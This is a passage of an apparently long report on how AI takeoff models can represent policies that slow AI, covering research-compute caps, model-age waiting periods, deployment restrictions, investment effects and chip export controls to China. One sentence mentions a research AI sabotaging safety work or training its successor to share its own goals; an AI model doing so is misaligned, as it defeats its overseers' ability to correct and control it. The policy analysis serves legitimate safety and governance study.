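The time capability takes to grow by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) rises from $1/k$ to $1/g$, an increase of 51 days under the 60-day wait and 13 days under the 14-day wait. Each 2.7-fold improvement is therefore delayed by slightly less than one waiting period, and milestones that need more improvement are delayed longer.

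By this measure, Gould and Bostock's 126 days correspond to about 2.5 such improvements and their 37 days to about 2.8. The similarity of these results suggests that the toy equation captures the main mechanism. The equation leaves out compute, human researchers and the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and the value of $k$ is only an example. Including human researchers would reduce the effect, since their contribution does not depend on which model the company may use.

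### Where each limit adds time

The next table compares the extra time per doubling of capability at three speeds of progress. The share limit slows progress threefold, which is roughly what the 15% cap would do if total compute stayed constant. The figures for the waiting periods come from the toy equation.

| Doubling time without any limit | Extra time: share limit | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | Nine-month wait |
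|---|---|---|---|---|
| 253 days ($k = 1$) | 506 days | 10 days | 39 days | 151 days |
| 84 days ($k = 3$) | 169 days | 9 days | 35 days | 125 days |
| 25 days ($k = 10$) | 51 days | 8 days | 29 days | 96 days |

A share limit multiplies the time each doubling takes, so it adds many days to a slow doubling and few to a fast one. A waiting period, such as the nine-month rule, adds nearly the same number of days at every speed. The nine-month rule adds less than a third as much time as the share limit when progress is slow, but almost twice as much when progress is fast.

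If takeoff speeds up as AI becomes more capable, a share limit will cause most of its delay at lower capability levels. The August simulations show this pattern, with the nine-month rule leading to faster progress than the compute floors at low capability and slower progress at high capability. Growth in total compute strengthens the contrast because it caps the delay from a share limit, while the toy equation has no such cap for a waiting period.

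The AI Futures Project considers extra time more valuable late in takeoff, when mistakes are more dangerous and the available AI can contribute more to safety research. A rule on the age of models also postpones the point at which an AI involved in research could sabotage that research or train its successor to share its own goals, a benefit that an estimate of delay does not include.

A model-age rule may also be easier to accept for people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself, because its effect grows with the speed of progress. The 60-day wait slows progress by only about 15% if $k$ stays near 1, as they expect, but by more than half if $k$ reaches 10.

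In the short term, though, a share limit probably has the larger effect, because people still do much of the research. In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from these estimates, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI assistance speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If so, even a complete ban on AI assistance would at first slow Anthropic by a factor of only about 1.7, compared with about 3 for a 15% cap. A rule requiring an older model would slow it less than a ban would.

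The gap could close quickly, because Lifland and colleagues now expect SAR to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down, and by then AI would be doing all the research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, two members of the AI Futures Project, posting as elifland and romeo (2026), judge the two approaches about equally good but slightly prefer caps. Leaving political feasibility aside, they would combine them, since a cap slows research immediately and a lag continues to slow it later. A modeler should simulate the two together instead of adding up their separate delays, because the cap slows growth, so older models are less outdated and the lag has less effect.

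### Compliance

These delays depend on companies following the rules, and enforcing a share limit requires checking what the chips are used for. Larsen and Dean want companies to log every job that runs on their chips, classify it as capabilities research or something else, and publish the totals after an independent auditor verifies them. On the proposal's website, also called *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), they argue that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%.

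If this means 6% of total compute, a company under the 15% cap could be using 21%, which would lower the slowdown factor from 3.2 to 2.4. Under the August floors, the effective share would rise from 10% to 16% and the factor would fall from 4.3 to 3.0. A modeler can allow for this by entering the share that auditors can enforce, which may be higher than the share set by law.

A waiting period requires auditors to know which model did a piece of work and whether that work was AI research. Anthropic's trial is voluntary, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check it. Anthropic has agreed to admit independent evaluators with access similar to that of employees. However, the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators at the AI companies are not getting the full access the companies promised, partly because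 they want to protect their intellectual property.

The wording of the rule matters as much as the number of days. If a 60-day wait starts with an early version of a model and also covers later versions, the company can train the model for those 60 days, then use the final version at once and lose no time. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes avoiding this by giving each saved version its own waiting period. The period begins when the company files a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. Until it ends, the company may continue training but may use that version only for safety testing.

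A company could also avoid a waiting period by improving its model in small steps. If the rule covers only large improvements over the previous version, ten successive gains of 5% could all be exempt, even though together they make the model 63% better. The proposal by annawang instead compares each version with the last model that completed the waiting period, so the gains add up until the rule applies.

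The same proposal considers blocking further training as well, but rejects the idea because companies would then submit fewer versions for testing. Better algorithms would also accumulate, ready for use when training resumed. A simulation of such a rule would need to include these unused improvements.

### Safety research that improves capabilities

The August simulation assumes that one-fifth of the compute for safety research also advances capabilities, which accounts for the extra 5%. Nobody has measured this fraction, and the slowdown is sensitive to it. The table applies the slowdown formula to a company that previously used 66% of its compute for capabilities, and it holds total compute constant.

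| Fraction of safety compute that advances capabilities | Effective capabilities share | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 7.4 |
| One-fifth | 10% | 4.3 |
| One-half | 17.5% | 2.8 |
| All | 30% | 1.8 |

Some research, such as work on making AI follow instructions more reliably, could improve both safety and usefulness. The AI Futures Project expects most projects to mix safety and capabilities research, and doubts that a regulator could separate the two. Its main solution is for companies to publish the research they do with their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would then pay for all of the work and share the results with its competitors, so it would have little reason to try.

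Publication weakens the incentive, but it also spreads any capabilities findings to every company. The AI Futures Model has no competing companies, so it cannot represent this effect. Too much openness could also make safety research less useful, because companies that had to publish their code would avoid running experiments on their best systems. The proposal therefore allows exceptions, such as for code that would reveal a model's architecture. It also starts with a safety floor of about 5% of compute, low enough to be acceptable even if all of it went to capabilities, and raises the floor to 25% only if the arrangement works.

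Larsen and Dean's definition instead counts mixed work as capabilities research. This makes the 15% allowance more meaningful, but it discourages safety research with useful side effects because that research uses up part of the allowance. They acknowledge that many borderline cases remain difficult to classify.

Anthropic's 14-day trial exempts safety and security work, and the company itself decides which work qualifies. In the toy equation, if a fifth of the newest model's contribution to capabilities continued through exempt projects, a 60-day wait at $k = 3$ would slow progress by a factor of 1.33 instead of 1.42.

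### Data made in advance

A company that knows when a share limit will begin can prepare for it. The AI Futures Project warns that a company might generate training data ahead of time, for example by having AI models write and check large numbers of solutions to programming problems. Once the limit applies, the company could use its remaining capabilities compute to train on the stored data.

A company that devotes 66% of its compute to capabilities uses as much in one month as a 15% cap would allow in 4.4 months, if total compute stays the same. This is an upper limit on what a month of preparation before the cap could provide, because stored data cannot replace every kind of research and loses value as models improve.

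Companies could also get data from outside while the limit is in force. A customer might use a company's model to generate training examples and then sell them back to the company, and the audit would record the work as serving customers. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on customer data.

Under a waiting period, the newest model is the more important source. It might produce useful data during permitted safety tests, which the company could train on as soon as the wait ended. A modeler could represent this by adding part of the new model's contribution all at once at the end of the wait. For a share limit, the modeler could add to the company's training compute after the start date.

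## Restricting deployment and discouraging investment

Many rules on AI apply to its use outside the companies that build it. A government may require a license before an AI system can give medical advice, make the developer liable for harm, or ban AI from courtrooms. Customers may also refuse to buy AI products. These restrictions and refusals don't remove any chips or stop any experiments, so in a simulation they slow AI research only if the model makes research depend on AI revenue.

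### Lags, ceilings and taxes

Takeoff models calculate the share of tasks that AI can do. To represent a restriction on deployment, the modeler adds the share of tasks that AI actually does and sets it below the share that AI can do.

| Edit | Rule in the model | Policies it can represent |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | Use today equals capability some months ago | Licensing, government review before release |
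| Ceiling | Use rises with capability up to a fixed share of tasks | Bans on certain uses, lasting public refusal |
| Tax | Running a model costs more | Token taxes, liability |

A token is a small unit of text that an AI system processes. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) defines a token tax as a surcharge on model use, charged at the point of sale. The rows can overlap. The blogger felipecalerof notes in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that liability can work like a tax and that a strict enough licensing rule works like a cap on training.

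A ceiling has to be low to hold back the economy much. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate how far output could rise if people kept a fraction $f$ of all tasks and AI supplied unlimited labor for the rest:

$$\text{maximum increase in output} = f^{(1-\rho)/\rho}$$

The parameter $\rho$ is negative, and a lower value means that the tasks left to people hold back the others more. GATE's default is −0.65.

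| Share of tasks kept for people | $\rho = -0.65$ | $\rho = -1$ | $\rho = -2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 345-fold | 100-fold | 32-fold |
| 30% | 21-fold | 11-fold | 6-fold |
| 50% | 6-fold | 4-fold | 3-fold |

A ban that covers only judges, lawyers and doctors would therefore allow enormous growth. The formula assumes that everyone who loses a job to AI moves into the remaining tasks. If nobody could move, keeping 10% of tasks for people would limit the increase to tenfold at $\rho = -1$.

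A ceiling also misrepresents when a ban would take effect. GATE ranks tasks from easiest to hardest for AI, so a ceiling of 90% blocks the hardest tenth and has no direct effect until AI can do everything else. A ban on AI in law would take effect immediately, because AI can already do some legal work.

In GATE, a permanent ceiling on the tasks AI may do eventually stops capability progress altogether, even though the rule only restricts deployment. The planner trains larger models only to automate more tasks or to make difficult tasks cheaper to run, so it has no reason to continue once AI can do the last permitted task at the lowest running cost. A real AI company would probably keep training, if only to build better AI researchers.

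Taxes are also awkward to model because GATE has no prices. The modeler would have to represent a 50% token tax by raising the compute that each digital worker needs by 50%, so the same chips would run a third fewer digital workers. This treats the tax as wasted computation, whereas a real tax gives the government money to spend.

### From customers to research

The slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish between capabilities takeoff (how quickly AI improves) and impact takeoff (how quickly its effect on the world grows). A deployment restriction slows impact takeoff directly, but it slows capabilities takeoff only indirectly. When customers use less AI, revenue or output falls, investment falls with it, and companies can afford fewer chips for training and experiments.

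The milestones in Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) measure AI capability rather than AI use, so a licensing delay affects their timing only if it reduces the money available for AI.

A toy equation shows how much the source of that money matters. Suppose that AI companies buy all their chips with revenue, and that revenue rises in proportion to the compute behind the models they can sell:

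$$C'(t) = k\,(1-\theta)\,C(t-\ell)$$

Here $C$ is compute, $\theta$ is the share of revenue that a tax removes, and $\ell$ is the lag between building a model and selling it. The constant $k$ is set so that compute triples every year when there is no restriction.

| Restriction | Yearly growth of compute | Years until compute is 100 times larger | The same, if compute follows a preset path |
|---|---|---|---|
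| None | 3-fold | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Tax that removes a sixth of revenue | 2.5-fold | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Lag of three months | 2.4-fold | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Lag of one year | 1.8-fold | 7.7 | 4.2 |

A one-year lag adds up to a delay of three and a half years because each generation of chips has to wait for revenue from the previous one. A revenue ceiling has no effect in this equation until revenue reaches it. Revenue would then stop growing, and the next tenfold increase in compute would take about eight years instead of two.

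These figures exaggerate the effect on real companies, which also raise money from investors, but investors pay attention to sales. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that companies will expand computing capacity in steps, releasing products to see how much they earn before committing to more capacity. A restriction that hides or reduces those earnings would delay the next expansion.

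GATE is a self-funding model because its planner pays for chips and research out of output. When output falls, the planner can protect AI investment by cutting consumption, but this makes the household worse off today.

In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, spending on AI is a share of GDP, and the modeler sets how quickly that share grows. A deployment restriction lowers GDP but does not change the share, so the modeler would also have to lower the share to represent discouraged investors. In the AI Futures Model, chip supply follows a preset curve, so even a worldwide ban on selling AI would not delay ASI. A ban would not delay ASI in Gan's model either, because compute doubles every six months regardless of sales.

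A result of zero may still be closer to the truth than it looks, because a deployment ban also frees chips. In Larsen and Dean's example budget, a company spends 19% of its compute on customers and 66% on capabilities research. If a ban moved all the customer compute to research, capabilities compute would rise by 29%. It would fall below its level without the ban only after lost revenue had pushed the company's total compute more than 22% below its original path. A deployment ban could therefore speed up research for a while before slowing it down.

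### Raising the cost of investment

Opposition to AI can also make investment harder. In spring 2026, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal pause on building data centers. Lawmakers in at least twelve states introduced similar proposals, according to Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), and one in Maine passed both chambers. *GATE* has no setting for such a pause, but a modeler might borrow its three features that reduce or discourage investment.

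The first is the adjustment cost, which makes rapid expansion expensive. If $x$ is the compute bought in a year divided by the compute already installed, the planner pays the normal price multiplied by

$$\frac{(1+ax)^{\chi}-1}{\chi a x}$$

The parameter $a$ sets how soon the extra cost appears, and $\chi$ how steeply it rises. With illustrative values of $a = 1$ year and $\chi = 3$, buying as much compute in a year as already exists costs 2.3 times the normal price, and buying twice as much costs 4.3 times. If $a$ is 2 years, the smaller purchase also costs 4.3 times the normal price.

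A higher $a$ can reasonably represent lawsuits, slow permits and local opposition, which make construction more expensive but still possible. It doesn't represent a moratorium well, because the planner can always build faster by paying more. A higher $a$ also raises the price of replacing worn-out chips, while a moratorium on new buildings would let companies put better chips in old ones.

The research wedge represents a gap between the social and private returns to research. A company that discovers a better algorithm captures only part of the benefit because competitors learn from it too, so it invests less than a planner would. With a wedge of 10, GATE's planner chooses spending as if only a tenth of each research dollar counted, and it does not adjust when research yields more than expected.

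The wedge could represent a tax on AI research or a rule that forces companies to publish their results. It would be a poor stand-in for public backlash, because it leaves the returns to buying chips and selling AI unchanged. This may be why *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) found that a wedge of 10 barely changed GATE's investment in the first year.

Adding uncertainty had a much larger effect. With this option, the planner considers several curves relating compute to automation. They are identical at first, but all except the true one level off before AI can do every task. When Potlogea and Ho combined the wedge with a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, initial investment in AI fell from 24% of world output to about 15%.

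A technical limit at 30% automation and a law that stops automation at 30% have much the same effect on an investor's profits. The uncertainty option is therefore the best of the three for representing fear of regulation. However, it cannot represent the regulation itself, because the true curve always reaches full automation. The fear also disappears permanently once AI passes 30%, whereas a legislature that has accepted 30% automation might still object to 60%.

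All three edits start from a baseline far from reality. GATE's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data center project. Potlogea and Ho do not know why the gap is so large, but they suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits. If so, that expectation already lowers actual investment, and a modeler who subtracts the full effect of a future backlash from a forecast based on actual investment would count part of it twice.

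### Announced and surprise restrictions

In a model with perfect foresight, such as GATE's baseline version, when investors learn of a restriction can matter as much as when it begins. Suppose a data center costs $100 million and would earn $30 million a year for five years, but a restriction on the use of AI will reduce those earnings to $10 million a year after two years. Investors who know this before building expect to earn $90 million in total, which is less than the data center costs, so they don't build it. Investors who learn of the restriction only when it begins would have expected $150 million and may already have built the data center.

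If investors know this today, they expect two good years and three bad ones, a total of $90 million. That is less than the $100 million they would spend, so they stop building immediately, two years before the restriction begins. If the restriction comes as a surprise, they continue to build until the day it starts. They then keep the existing data centers running, because the $100 million is already spent and running them still earns $10 million a year.

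Economists call an unexpected change of this kind an MIT shock. To simulate one, the modeler first runs the model as if the restriction didn't exist. They then take the chips, software and capital that the economy has accumulated by the day of the surprise and solve the model again from that point, with the restriction now known. A GATE user would need to do this to represent a sudden ban.

Early warning can increase investment instead of reducing it. If a government announced a moratorium on data centers two years in advance, companies would have a reason to build as many as possible before it started. GATE's adjustment costs would limit the rush by making each additional data center more expensive. In the AI Futures Model and the Full Takeoff Model, an announcement has no effect because nobody in them looks ahead.

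Real investors usually consider a ban possible long before it passes, so they invest less than if they had never thought of it and more than if they were certain of it. A simulation that treats the ban as an MIT shock assumes that investors give it zero probability until it happens, so it overstates how many chips exist on that day.

### Can regulation prevent explosive growth?

Economists who study advanced AI use "explosive growth" to mean world output growing by more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate. The question of whether regulation could prevent such growth is older and broader than the question of how long a particular rule would delay ASI.

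Erdil and Besiroglu take seriously the possibility that governments will restrict AI. Training advanced AI requires huge, visible data centers, which makes it easier to regulate than most software. Governments could restrict large training runs, ban unsupervised AI in hospitals and courtrooms, or interpret copyright law so strictly that AI becomes unprofitable. They might do so after a frightening failure of an AI system.

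But Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth. Countries that give up AI would lose wealth and military power, and the restrictions would become harder to enforce as algorithms improved. They cite estimates from computer vision that the compute needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{27}$ FLOP to train today would take $10^{26}$ in two and a half to four and a half years. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, which arms control has limited without stopping their spread, and to textile machinery, which Britain tried to keep secret between the 1780s and 1840s but failed to because of smugglers.

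Their argument is stronger against a permanent block than against a delay. Regulation would count as blocking explosive growth only if it held growth near historical rates for several decades. A rule that worked for five years would not count, though five years would be a very large delay in a takeoff simulation. The nuclear comparison also supports the possibility of long delays, since most countries still have no nuclear weapons.

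Potlogea and Ho's later simulations suggest a more specific target for regulators. In GATE's default version, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI can do between 50% and 70%. When the simulations include the wedge, uncertainty and workers who can't change jobs, growth is still 12% at 40% automation and becomes explosive around full automation. At first sight, a law would need to keep AI out of about half the economy to prevent explosive growth.

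That reading probably understates the effect of regulation. The planner in these runs invests heavily at 30% automation because full automation lies ahead. Under a permanent ceiling, much of that investment would be pointless, and growth would be slower from the start. Potlogea and Ho themselves consider the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

### Whether automating AI research is enough

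Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that regulation could slow the use of AI in fields such as medicine and law without preventing a takeoff. In his view, once AI can automate AI research, it will quickly solve the remaining problems.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, tested this claim with a growth model in which better AI speeds up research and higher output pays for more chips. Growth becomes explosive if

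$$0.53 f_A + f_Y + r_S f_S + 5 f_h > 1$$

Each $f$ is the share of labor that AI has automated: $f_A$ in general research, $f_Y$ in producing goods and services, $f_S$ in software research and $f_h$ in chip research. The number in front of each measures how strongly that activity feeds back into growth. Estimates of $r_S$ range from about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish to 1.3 for other software.

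The condition makes it possible to check which restrictions on deployment matter. In every row below, AI does all software research.

| What else AI does | Sum if $r_S = 0.825$ | Sum if $r_S = 1.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.83 | 1.30 |
| 5% of all other work | 1.15 | 1.63 |
| The same, but no production of goods and services | 1.10 | 1.58 |
| The same, but no chip research | 0.90 | 1.38 |

If $r_S$ is 1.3, software research alone brings the sum above 1. If it is 0.825, a little automation elsewhere is needed to pass 1, and about three-quarters of what that automation adds comes from chip research. In that case, banning AI from chip design would bring the sum below 1, but banning it from offices and factories would not.

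*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the work, includes a simulation in which fully automated software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years, meaning that growth in the equations becomes infinite. The 2025 version left out adjustment costs and the time needed to build factories, both of which would slow the chip loop. It also assumed that plentiful inputs can always replace scarce ones, which favors an explosion. The newer paper reports that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough.

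Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives a probability of about 50% that the software feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, compared with 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. A broad restriction on deployment would mainly weaken chip production, because that loop depends most on money from the rest of the economy. By these estimates, the restriction would weaken the loop most likely to sustain acceleration, and software would have roughly even odds of sustaining it alone.

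*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that software research still needs chips and data, and a shortage of either could slow it. Deployment matters again if that shortage arrives before AI becomes much more capable, because companies would then need revenue to continue.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating explosive growth in output and explosive progress in AI as the same thing. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues on their results, says that AI may greatly increase production *if* companies deploy it throughout the economy. A government that successfully restricted deployment could prevent explosive growth in output while AI kept improving inside the laboratories.

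### Taxing use or limiting research

Irwin and colleagues support token taxes to protect government revenue and living standards as AI replaces taxable workers. They argue that such taxes are enforceable and collect money in the country where people use AI, wherever the model runs. The economist Simon Johnson instead supports a tax on computing to slow automation, according to briancalbrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. PYMNTS reports that Pascual Restrepo of Yale objects that higher computing costs would also slow drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection.

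felipecalerof's essay argues that if governments needed to slow AI down, the best policy would depend on the kind of harm. The greatest dangers from misaligned or misused AI come from more capable models, so a flat token tax, which reduces the use of every model, targets the wrong thing. The tax does address the cause of unemployment, but it doesn't distinguish AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them. A data center moratorium restricts ordinary use, including scientific tools such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, as much as it restricts research.

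For catastrophic risks, felipecalerof recommends capping the total compute each company can use for research in a year. Companies below the cap would pay a tax that rises as they approach it, and a separate limit would cover individual training runs. Companies that showed they could manage faster progress safely could earn a higher cap. The reasoning is that a tax suits harms that grow gradually, but a cap is better for those that appear suddenly past some threshold. Taxes also become less effective over time, because companies are willing to pay more as AI becomes more valuable.

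To address unemployment, the essay proposes a deployment tax that is higher for more capable models. It would apply only if evidence showed that the most capable AI was replacing workers. If job losses depended on how much AI was used instead, a flat tax would be better. Two practical problems are that regulators lack a good measure of capability and that customers can switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if the tax is too high.

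The essay uses illustrative curves rather than a simulation, but results from the AI Futures Model support its main comparison. In that model, freezing compute for training and experiments at the start of 2027 delayed AC by nine years. A moratorium on all compute growth would have this effect, and so would capping research compute at its 2027 level, which would still let companies buy more chips to serve customers. Unlike a limit on the share of compute used for research, a fixed cap does not loosen as a company grows.

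The model leaves out the main differences between the two policies. Under a research cap, growing sales would give companies more money, more chips and a stronger incentive to pass off research as customer service. A company might also split into several firms, each with its own cap. The essay acknowledges that caps would hold back only the leading companies and let their competitors catch up. Neither the AI Futures Model, which has a single company, nor GATE, which has a single planner, can represent this.

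## Export controls as a cut to one country's chip supply

An export control restricts one country's chip supply but not the rest of the world's. The main example is the restriction on selling advanced AI chips to China, which the US government introduced in October 2022 and has revised several times since. To simulate it, a modeler needs to estimate China's compute over time with and without the control. The modeler can't get either estimate from the text of the rule, because Chinese companies can replace some of what they can't buy.

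### From a rule to a compute path

The modeler can build each path from its sources:

$$C_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,C_t + L + M + qD$$

$C$ is the computing power of the chips in the country, and $\delta$ is the share that companies retire each year. During the year, the country adds legal imports $L$, smuggled chips $M$ and domestic chips $D$, with $q$ adjusting for the lower quality of domestic chips. Companies can also rent computing power $R$ in foreign data centers, which gives them $C + R$ in total. Stockpiled chips add to $L$ once companies install them, and a stockpile of imported components raises $D$ until it runs out.

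An export control lowers $L$, which gives companies a reason to increase $M$, $D$ and $R$. A modeler who subtracts only the lost sales will therefore overstate the cut to the country's chip supply.

Analysts add up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents (H100e). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this means dividing a chip's peak operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

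### American policy in late 2026

In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, an improved version of the H100, to approved Chinese customers. The rule that followed in January 2026 provides for case-by-case review, limits shipments to half the quantity sold to American customers and imposes a 25% tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia still cannot sell its newer Blackwell chips to China.

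Few H200s reached China, mainly because its government restricted imports to reduce dependence on American technology. In July, an American official told Congress that only a very small quantity had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. By November, about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. On November 17, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the chips, without explaining why.

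Two days later, a new American rule on rented compute took effect. Exporters now need a license to supply any data center, anywhere, that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 H100s. Most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need a license. The rule could still change, since the Commerce Department is accepting comments until January 18, 2027, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). China has threatened countermeasures.

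### China's compute at the end of 2026

The table applies the equation to 2026, in millions of H100e. It assumes that companies retire no chips.

| Source | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and domestic chips acquired through 2025 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Chips smuggled through 2025 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 1.6 |
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 1.4 |
| Legal imports in 2026 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
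| Chips smuggled in 2026 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 1.29 |
| **Chips in China** | **2.2** | **3.3** | **6.1** |
| Rented abroad | 0.67 | 1.1 | 9.0 |
| **Total available** | **2.9** | **4.4** | **15.1** |

The smuggling figures through 2025 are from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The 1.2 million figure for legal and domestic chips follows from the same paper. For 2026, the table repeats the 2025 smuggling estimate, though smuggling could have fallen after American prosecutors broke up several large operations, or risen as smugglers switched to more powerful chips.

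Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. First, it scaled up the nearly 300,000 H100e alleged in court cases and news reports, assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling becomes public. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each handles. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100e, respectively. An earlier ChinaTalk estimate of 452,000 is in the same range but is not independent evidence, because both it and Epoch AI's count of sellers build on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank.

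Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100 chips in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Chips built with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory account for about 390,000 of Huawei's total, and the low estimate excludes them. The high estimate, the most Epoch AI considers likely, is 6% of Nvidia's output. These figures don't include other Chinese chipmakers.

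The high case for legal imports assumes that China admits all 600,000 chips from Hong Kong before the end of the year.

Rented compute is the least certain entry, accounting for about two-thirds of the difference between the low and high totals. Adding up all the high values exaggerates that range, since the entries are unlikely to reach their extremes together. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports a projection by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, that rented compute could make up a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026. The low and high values for rented compute are bounds from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, which stresses that nobody outside the cloud companies knows the true amount.

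Official statistics do little to narrow the range. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing capacity as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. Retiring old chips at GATE's rate of 30% a year would lower the central total by about 0.6 million.

The quality adjustment depends on what the chips are for. H100e measures performance on paper, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to do worse in practice because their software is immature. The Chinese company DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on them, even with help from Huawei's engineers. If the chips achieved half their rated performance in training, Huawei's contribution would fall to 0.44 million. The chips compare better on memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a finished model runs.

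To convert compute totals into time, the modeler needs to know how long a given shortage delays progress. ChinaTalk cites an IFP estimate that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese competitors, which should give them a lead of about 13 months before accounting for any copying. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so each halving of compute delays progress by a little over three months.

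By this rule, the fivefold range in the table corresponds to about eight months of Chinese progress. Ending all foreign rental would delay Chinese AI by about six weeks in the central case and four months in the high case. Releasing the H200s in Hong Kong would speed it up by less than three weeks. These conversions are rough because IFP compared leading companies, while the table covers a whole country.

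### China's share in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), its supplement on chips, starts from the world's supply and divides it among countries and companies. In this forecast, the world's stock reaches 100 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by December 2027, and China's share stays roughly constant at 12% to 14%.

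The forecast assumes that the United States continues to enforce its controls poorly, that smuggling remains substantial and that Chinese chips stay about three years behind Nvidia's. Dean also assigned China half of the compute owned outside China and the United States, because much of it is in Malaysia and Singapore. The forecast has only one path for China, with the controls in place, so it does not estimate the delay they cause.

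Dean's forecast of 25 million H100e of new chips worldwide in 2026 has held up well, and is close to Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia alone. His share for China now looks somewhat high. It implies that China would have around 12 million H100e at the end of 2027, which would require its total to nearly triple in a year from the central estimate of 4.4 million. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 1 million H100e a year by 2028 if it relies on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, so most of the increase would have to come from imports, smuggling or rental.

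Other recent estimates are a little lower. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China, counting Chinese chips, and 72% in the United States. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about AI in Europe, uses AI Futures Project figures that put China's share at 11% in 2026 and nearly 16% by the end of the decade.

In AI 2027, how China uses its compute matters more than its share of the world total. At the end of 2024, Chinese companies devoted 2% to 3% of the world's compute to developing advanced AI. By the end of 2027, a single national project has about 12%, compared with 15% to 20% for the leading American company. Pooling multiplies the Chinese effort's share of world compute by four to six without any increase in the country's share. *Why America Wins*, a later article from the AI Futures Project, gives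 the national project 10% of world compute, out of China's 15%. A simulation that tracks only the national total would miss this change, which is larger than the effect of most export rules.

### Why a one-time cut is too simple

Export controls on chips for China have changed repeatedly since 2022, so a simulation would represent them better as several policy changes than as a single permanent drop in China's compute. In April 2025, the United States restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. It lifted the restriction in July, and China then limited imports of the same chip. Legal imports can't exceed what either government allows, so the American decision to permit H200 sales barely changed China's supply in 2026. It would also help to treat China's import rules as a separate limit in the simulation.

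The drop would also come too soon, because an export control leaves installed chips in use and mainly slows the growth of the stock. In the central case, China starts 2027 with 3.3 million H100e of its own. If it would otherwise have added 1.4 million a year, as in 2026, and a stricter control halved that, its stock would be only 15% lower after one year than without the stricter control, and 28% lower after three. The effect would grow faster if China's purchases would otherwise have been increasing.

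Stockpiling further delays the effect of export controls. Before the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, Chinese companies accumulated more than 10 million units, enough for 1 to 2 million Huawei chips. Epoch AI expects them to use up this supply in 2026, so the restriction may affect production most in 2027.

Domestic production then recovers gradually. China's largest memory maker could increase the capacity it devotes to high-bandwidth memory from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 under optimistic assumptions. That would be many times its current output but less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

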